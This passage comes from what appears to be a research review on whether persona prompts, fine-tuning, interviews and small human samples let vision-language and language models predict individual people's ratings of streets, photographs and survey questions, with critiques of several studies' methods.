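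Watanabe's results include evidence of both seeing and recalling. Reversing the misleading parts of a drawing usually reversed Sonnet's answer, so the answer depended partly on the image. But for several figures, the models reported an illusion in control drawings that should not produce one. Watanabe could not tell whether the models perceive illusions or have learned how people describe them. Recall could plausibly explain Gemini's change, but Chen's test of the persona doesn't prove it. Testing the same persona on control drawings would help, because a model that relied on recall would probably report illusions there too.

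A model's errors can be about as large as people's but have a different cause. On average, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's errors on the illusion with fins were 99% as large as people's. People misjudge the line whether the fins point outwards or inwards, but the model misjudged it only when they pointed outwards, because it counted part of the fins as part of the line.

### How far this applies to taste and safety

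A confident cyclist and a concerned one can see the same traffic and disagree about whether the street is safe, so a model can simulate either without losing any information about the photograph. The failure of personas with blurred vision is therefore weak evidence that cyclist personas will fail. Cyclist personas could work even if they don't change how the model represents the street.

Changing the image is also less useful for studying opinions. In Legge and colleagues' experiment, simulated low vision increased the size of the smallest print participants could read by about seven chart lines, but they ranked the fonts in much the same order of preference with and without it. Filtering a photograph of a street cannot simulate a nervous cyclist, because nervous cyclists differ from others in how they judge the street.

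The subtitle results are more relevant because they concern preferences. As in Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's study of photographs, the recorded facts did not predict individual preferences, so the models had little information for predicting them. The models' failure to reproduce group differences is harder to explain, because the real groups clearly differed and the cards stated each viewer's group.

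The personas in the reading test followed the most obvious number on the card and did not reproduce the readers who departed from it. This also adds to the concern that a cyclist persona would rely too heavily on the rider's type.

An older person with cataracts may avoid a street at night both because headlights dazzle them and because they are afraid of falling. A researcher could add glare to the photograph and describe the fear in a persona, then compare the model's ratings with those of people who have cataracts. Chen tested filters and personas separately, so the results don't show whether combining them would work.

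## Models given training data or a person's own answers

Simulated viewers built only from descriptions have mostly failed to reproduce how real viewers differ. Researchers could improve them with human data by training the model on other people's ratings, showing it some of the simulated person's own answers, or correcting its ratings afterwards. But more accurate ratings wouldn't show that the persona is working, because human data also teaches a model which images people like and how they use the scale. To find out what the persona adds, researchers have to compare the model with one given the same data but no persona.

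### A model trained on cyclists' ratings

Dai and colleagues trained a model to rate streets as each of the four types of cyclist. Their 427 participants each rated about 29 panoramas, drawn from 200 stretches of road, for a total of 12,400 assessments. Some images were copies that an image generator had edited, for example by adding a bike lane or changing its width, colour or barrier. Real streets usually differ in many ways at once, so pairing an original with an edited copy makes it easier to learn the effect of a single feature. The survey took about five minutes, or some ten seconds per image, so the ratings are probably quite noisy.

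Dai and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which means that they continued its training on the new data. They used a mixture of three kinds of example:

- *Ratings only* (45% of the mixture).
- *Ratings and factors* (40%). The factors were the things a rider said had influenced the rating, such as traffic.
- *Ratings, factors and reasoning* (15%). Transport researchers wrote the reasoning for about 2,000 examples, based on the rider's own ratings and factors.

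A model trained only on ratings was off by an average of 0.75 points on the four-step scale. Adding the factors reduced this to 0.73, and adding the reasoning reduced it to 0.71.

The last step was preference training. The model wrote two explanations for each of 500 examples, three transport experts chose the better one, and further training made the model more likely to write explanations like those the experts preferred.

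The table compares the trained model with GPT-4o, which received only a prompt, and with a random forest trained on the same survey:

| | Average error | Exact matches | Correlation with riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 1.00 | 30% | .25 |
| Trained VLM | 0.71 | 41% | .48 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 45% | .50 |

Training on human ratings clearly helped the VLM, but the random forest, a much simpler model, did slightly better on all three measures. The trained VLM's main advantage is its ability to explain its ratings as well. It was better than a second version of the random forest at naming the factors riders mentioned, with an F1 score of .49 compared with .31.

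Preference training raised the explanations' score for "persona consistency" from .92 to .95. GPT-4o, which was the judge, still gave its own explanations a higher score. The transport experts who chose between explanations were also asked to consider persona consistency, so the training partly taught the model to write what such experts expect each type of cyclist to say.

#### Whether the cyclist type contributed

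Dai and colleagues do not report a version of their model without the cyclist type. They call persona-specific assessment "a fundamental design requirement rather than an optional feature", and justify it by showing that some riders' ratings varied much more from street to street than others'. How much a rider's ratings varied was unrelated to their average rating, which Dai and colleagues take as proof that riders really differ rather than just use the scale differently.

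That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one rider rates four streets 1, 1, 4 and 4, and another rates them 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both average 2.5 and prefer the same two streets, but the first rider's ratings have nine times the variance. The two may only be using the scale differently. Even if the differences between riders are real, they may not correspond to the four types.

The random forest's results are some reason to doubt that telling the VLM the cyclist's type helped much. The random forest's listed inputs include objects detected in the image, map data such as speed limits, and a numerical summary of the image, but not cyclist type. If the list is complete, the random forest predicted the same rating for a fearless rider and a concerned one, and still matched the VLM that was told the type.

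The types must be at least somewhat informative, since Dai and colleagues formed them from the same people's comfort ratings. But 87% of the riders belonged to the two middle types, whose average comfort differed by only about half a point on a five-point scale (2.97 and 3.45). Knowing which of the two a rider belongs to may not improve a prediction much.

Dai and colleagues also don't break down the results by type. The rarest type, "no way no how", made up 4.9% of the sample, or about 21 people. They would have supplied only about 600 of the 12,400 assessments, so the model could be badly wrong about them without much effect on the overall correlation. The study doesn't describe how the researchers separated training data from test data either. If the same riders or streets appeared in both, the model might do worse on new ones.

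A planner would need to know whether the trained model correctly predicts the differences between rider types' ratings. Adding a protected lane to a busy road should raise concerned riders' ratings much more than fearless riders' ratings, so Dai and colleagues could use the edited images to compare the model's increase for each type with the real one. They could also retrain the model without the types, or with the types shuffled between riders, to see whether its predictions got worse.

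### Predicting one person's taste in photographs

Research on personalised image aesthetics tries to predict how much a particular person will like a picture. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Profile-aware Multimodal LLM*, present P-MLLM, which relies on a profile. PRAC, from Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging*, learns from a person's own ratings. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, add an interview. The systems need very different amounts of information:

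| System | Information about the person | Compared with | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-MLLM | A profile | Other prediction methods | People who supplied no ratings |
| PRAC | 10 or 100 of their ratings, and a profile to help choose them | Earlier methods given as many ratings | New images, for 113 people outside the general training data |
| Interview system | 255 of their ratings and a 35-question interview | Other models, other people, and the same person two weeks later | 45 new photographs each, for the 30 people interviewed |

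#### A profile without any ratings

P-MLLM is the closest of the three to an ordinary persona prompt, but it was trained to use profiles. Its language model is unchanged, and added components feed it information from the image. They select this information while the model processes the profile, so the model can use different information from the same picture for different profiles.

Wang, Wei and colleagues report that P-MLLM performs competitively and remains effective when the profile is coarse. A few facts about a person may be enough, but the same result could also occur if the model mostly ignored the profile and judged the picture.

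Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists P-MLLM's scores as .557 on the photographs in PARA and .413 on the paintings in LAPIS. The scores are rank correlations, which compare the order of two sets of ratings. The reliability figures from Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad imply that a model that just predicted each picture's true average could correlate with individual ratings at about .69 on PARA and .43 on LAPIS. The comparison is rough, because those are ordinary correlations on a selection of the pictures. Still, P-MLLM's scores are no higher than a model might reach without a profile, so they are not evidence that the profile helped.

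#### Ten or a hundred of a person's ratings

PRAC starts with a VLM that Yang and colleagues trained to predict how the public's ratings of a picture are distributed. They then adapt it to one person:

1. The system chooses which of the person's rated images to learn from. It gives 70% of the weight to how much it expects the public to disagree about an image, and 30% to how much a persona prompt with the person's profile changes its prediction.
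2. It fine-tunes a small add-on to the model using the person's ratings of those images.
3. It finds six other people whose ratings call for similar changes to the model, and combines their add-ons into one for the target person.

The profile is used only in the first step, and even there it has less influence than public disagreement. Yang and colleagues tested how much the steps contributed. These are the rank correlations for 40 new people on PARA:

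| | 10 own ratings | 100 own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Images chosen at random | .634 | .672 |
| Images chosen by the system | .640 | .701 |
| Images chosen by the system, plus similar raters | .707 | .733 |

Choosing the images raised the correlation by .006 with ten ratings and by .029 with a hundred. The profile can account for only part of this gain. Yang and colleagues found that personality traits mattered to the choice of images, but the model learned a person's taste from their ratings.

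The six similar raters helped most when the target person had supplied only ten ratings. This fits the idea that people with similar taste can stand in for each other, even if their demographics differ. However, combining six add-ons might help just by averaging out their errors. A comparison with six randomly chosen raters would show how much their similarity matters.

Giving PRAC 100 of a person's own ratings instead of 10 also raised its correlation, by .03 to .09 across the four collections that Yang and colleagues used. They don't report how well the general model did before it learned from any of the person's ratings, so we can't tell how much of the correlation reflects personal taste rather than preferences most people share. Shared preferences probably account for much of it.

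Other models also rely on ratings from new users, even when they include demographics. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes a model that takes an image, the viewer's age, gender, education and art experience, and a code learned from that viewer's ratings. For someone new, the model needs 15 to 25 of their ratings to estimate the code. Similarly, in the subtitle experiment, ten of a viewer's own choices improved predictions and the persona added nothing.

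#### An interview about taste

Abe and colleagues had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from the PARA dataset on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model then interviewed each person in a text chat. It asked 35 questions about the subjects they like, the images that move them, and their general tastes, and followed up on their answers.

The prediction system includes a conventional image model that learns from the public's ratings and then from 255 of the person's own. A language model reads the interview, looks at photographs for which the predictions were wrong, and proposes features that might explain the errors, such as "suggests a quiet moment alone". Another language model scores every photograph on each feature, and a statistical model combines these scores with the image model's prediction.

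On the 45 photographs held back for testing, the full system was off by an average of 0.549 points, and the image model alone by 0.561. The difference is statistically significant but only about a hundredth of a point.

Each participant studied five others' 255 ratings and interview summaries, then predicted how those five would rate the test photographs. For 22 of the 30 people, the system was more accurate than the best of the five human predictors. The image model without the interview also beat the best human predictor for 22 of the 30, so the interview doesn't explain why the system outperformed people.

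People tended to err towards their own taste, so someone who liked a photograph more than the target person did usually predicted too high a rating. This is a reason not to rely on a designer's guess about what users will like, even when the designer has seen many of their ratings.

The system's predictions were also closer to a person's original ratings than the ratings that person gave the same photographs at least two weeks later. This doesn't mean that the system understood their taste better than they did, because a person's ratings vary randomly from one occasion to the next. If that variation averages half a point, a perfect prediction of how much the person usually likes a photograph would be off by 0.5, while two of their own ratings would differ by about 0.7 because both vary.

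Abe and colleagues conclude that the interview was crucial, because the system significantly outperformed the image model with it (0.549 against 0.561) but not without it (0.552). The right comparison is between the two versions of the system, and they differ by only 0.003 points. The researchers also tried nine other ways of combining the features. In eight of them the interview made the predictions slightly worse, and in the ninth it made no difference to three decimal places:

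| Method | With interview | Without interview |
|---|---|---|
| Main system | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| Random forest, with the image model | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Linear regression, with the image model | 0.573 | 0.569 |
| Random forest, features only | 0.607 | 0.598 |
| Linear regression, features only | 0.669 | 0.615 |

An interview may add little once someone has rated 255 photographs. It might be more useful for someone who has rated only ten, or none, but this experiment did not test that.

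### Interviews and survey answers in text simulations

Interviews have been much more useful for predicting survey answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys, a personality test, five economic games with real money and five experiments, and repeated these measures two weeks later.

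In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant. It received either their demographics, a short paragraph they had written about themselves, their answers to other survey questions, their interview, or the interview and survey answers together. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the information in the prompt. The table shows how often the simulated answers matched the participant's on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

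| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics beat always guessing the most common answer by about one percentage point. Predictions based on the interview and survey answers together beat it by 13.5 points, which is two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. A model as capable as Opus 5.5 can therefore predict individuals quite well, but only if it is given much more information about them than a normal persona card contains.

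The result for the self-written paragraph shows that a description in someone's own words isn't enough. These paragraphs covered the participant's background, personality and demographics, much like a detailed persona. The interviews averaged about 6,500 words and included people's views on specific issues.

#### Whether training can replace information about the person

Park and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to use demographics better. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' answers to the survey questions, then tested it on others. The fine-tuned model matched 62.2% of answers when given only demographics, and 75.2% when given interviews and survey answers, up from 69.0% before fine-tuning.

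Training on hundreds of other people's answers to the same questions did little to improve predictions from demographic profiles. This suggests that the main problem is that demographics only weakly predict an individual's answers, rather than that models misread demographics. The regressions on photograph and painting ratings pointed to the same problem.

A language model wasn't essential for the more detailed predictions either. A conventional statistical model trained on other participants' demographics and survey answers matched 72.6%, almost the same as Opus 5.5 with interviews and survey answers. But Opus 5.5 didn't need other people's answers to the questions it was predicting, so a researcher could use it to predict answers to new questions.

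#### Lost variation and exaggerated differences

The interviews and survey answers also reduced some known faults of silicon samples. Park and colleagues found that adding this information to demographics closed 57% of the gap between simulated and human data in the spread of answers. For example, if simulated answers had half the human SD with demographics only, the added information would raise their SD to about 79% of the human SD.

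The extra information also closed 60% of the gap in how strongly people's attitudes followed their political ideology. Fine-tuning closed a median of 69% of the gap across eight faults, compared with 53.5% for the prompted model. Much of the distortion remained in both cases.

The improvement did not extend to the economic games. The simulated choices were off by an average of 0.27 when the model was given demographics, and by 0.29 when it was given interviews and survey answers. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Simulated players were also too rational, and more information about the participants did not reliably correct this. Detailed information about someone's opinions may therefore help a model predict their other opinions without helping it predict what they do.

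In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they work, then had simulated versions of them evaluate ideas for new AI products. The simulated evaluations had a realistic overall distribution but did not match those of the specific people interviewed, so a company could use them to estimate how many people would like an idea, but not to identify which ones.

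None of these text studies asked people to rate images. For bikeability, the most similar approach would be to give the model a rider's own answers instead of a type. Dai and colleagues could use the eight comfort ratings from which they formed the types. Two "interested but concerned" riders may have quite different comfort ratings, but a model given only the type label can't tell them apart. It could if it were given all eight ratings, or each rider's ratings of a few other streets. The VLM would still need to be compared with a simple statistical model given the same information, since comfort ratings can predict street ratings without a VLM.

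### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

A researcher who can't train a model can still use a small survey to correct its output. Suppose a city has profiles of 1,000 cyclists and simulates all their ratings of one street, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also asks a random 50 of the real cyclists:

| | Simulated average | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 surveyed cyclists | 3.5 | 2.9 |
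| All 1,000 cyclists | 3.4 | Unknown |

For the 50 surveyed cyclists, the simulated ratings are too high by an average of 3.5 − 2.9 = 0.6. The city subtracts this error from the simulated average for everyone:

corrected average = 3.4 − 0.6 = 2.8

The result is slightly lower than the survey's average of 2.9. The simulation suggests that the 50 people surveyed are a little more positive than the rest, and the correction adjusts for this.

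*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that uses this idea and calculates a valid margin of error. If the 50 people are a random sample, the correction removes the simulation's average error, even if the simulated ratings are very poor. But whether the estimate is more precise than one from the 50 real ratings alone depends on how well the simulation distinguishes between individuals.

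#### When the simulated ratings add nothing

If the model ignores the profiles and gives the street 3.4 for every cyclist, its error for the 50 surveyed cyclists is 3.4 − 2.9 = 0.5, and the corrected average is 3.4 − 0.5 = 2.9. This is the average of the 50 real ratings, so the 1,000 simulated ratings add nothing. The same happens whenever a model gives every respondent the same rating for an image, however accurate its average is.

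With a large number of simulated ratings, the benefit depends on r, the correlation between real and simulated ratings of the same street by different people. If researchers give the simulated ratings the best possible weight, n real ratings become as informative as:

n / (1 − r²)

With a correlation of .2, the corrected average from 50 real ratings would be about as precise as the plain average of 52. With a correlation of .6, it would be about as precise as the plain average of 78. Giving the simulated ratings full weight, as in the simple example, can make the result less precise than using the real ratings alone. If the real and simulated ratings have the same spread and correlate at .2, the corrected average is only as precise as the plain average of 31 real ratings.

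The trained bikeability model's correlation of .48 can't be used in this formula, because much of it may come from predicting which streets riders generally prefer. For one street, only differences between riders matter, and personas have been worst at predicting these. Human data is more useful when the city has many streets to rate. The city can survey cyclists about some streets and use their answers to calibrate the model's ratings of the rest, which can work well even without personas.

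#### Correcting a group gap

Subtracting one overall error from everyone's ratings doesn't change the gap between groups. Suppose the simulated averages are 4.2 for confident riders and 1.8 for concerned ones, and the real averages are 3.8 and 2.6. Shifting both simulated averages by the same amount leaves their gap at 2.4 points, twice the real gap of 1.2. To correct the simulated gap, researchers have to estimate the error separately for each group.

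This requires enough real people in each group. A random sample of 50 cyclists would include only two or three members of a type that makes up 5% of riders. The city would have to recruit more riders of that type, just as it would to measure the gap without a simulation.

#### Learning a more detailed correction

Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, use human data to train a separate correction model. They ask a language model the same question several times for each profile, then give the correction model the question and all of the answers. The correction model predicts either the population's average answer or one respondent's answer. For individual predictions, it also receives information about the respondent.

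Giving a correction model all the simulated answers, rather than their average, can reduce its error because the spread of the answers may be informative. In an artificial test, Jiang and Liu made the correct answer depend partly on how ambiguous a question was, and made the simulated answers vary more for ambiguous questions. The correction model's squared prediction error was .330 with one simulated answer, .148 with the average of eight, and about .077 with all eight.

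They then tested the method on two sets of survey answers and one set of answers to school maths questions. Compared with the uncorrected simulated answers, it reduced error for individuals by 24% and 27% on the two surveys and by up to 71% on the maths questions. For population averages, it reduced error by up to 58%. A language model may correctly answer maths questions that many pupils get wrong, leaving a large error to correct.

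These reductions show how much human data improves the simulated answers, but not how much the simulated answers contribute to the corrected prediction, because the correction model also learns from the questions and respondents. Testing that contribution would require a second correction model given the same human data but no simulated answers. The method also requires the repeated answers to vary in an informative way. If a VLM gives a photograph the same score every time, collecting eight answers provides no more information than collecting one.
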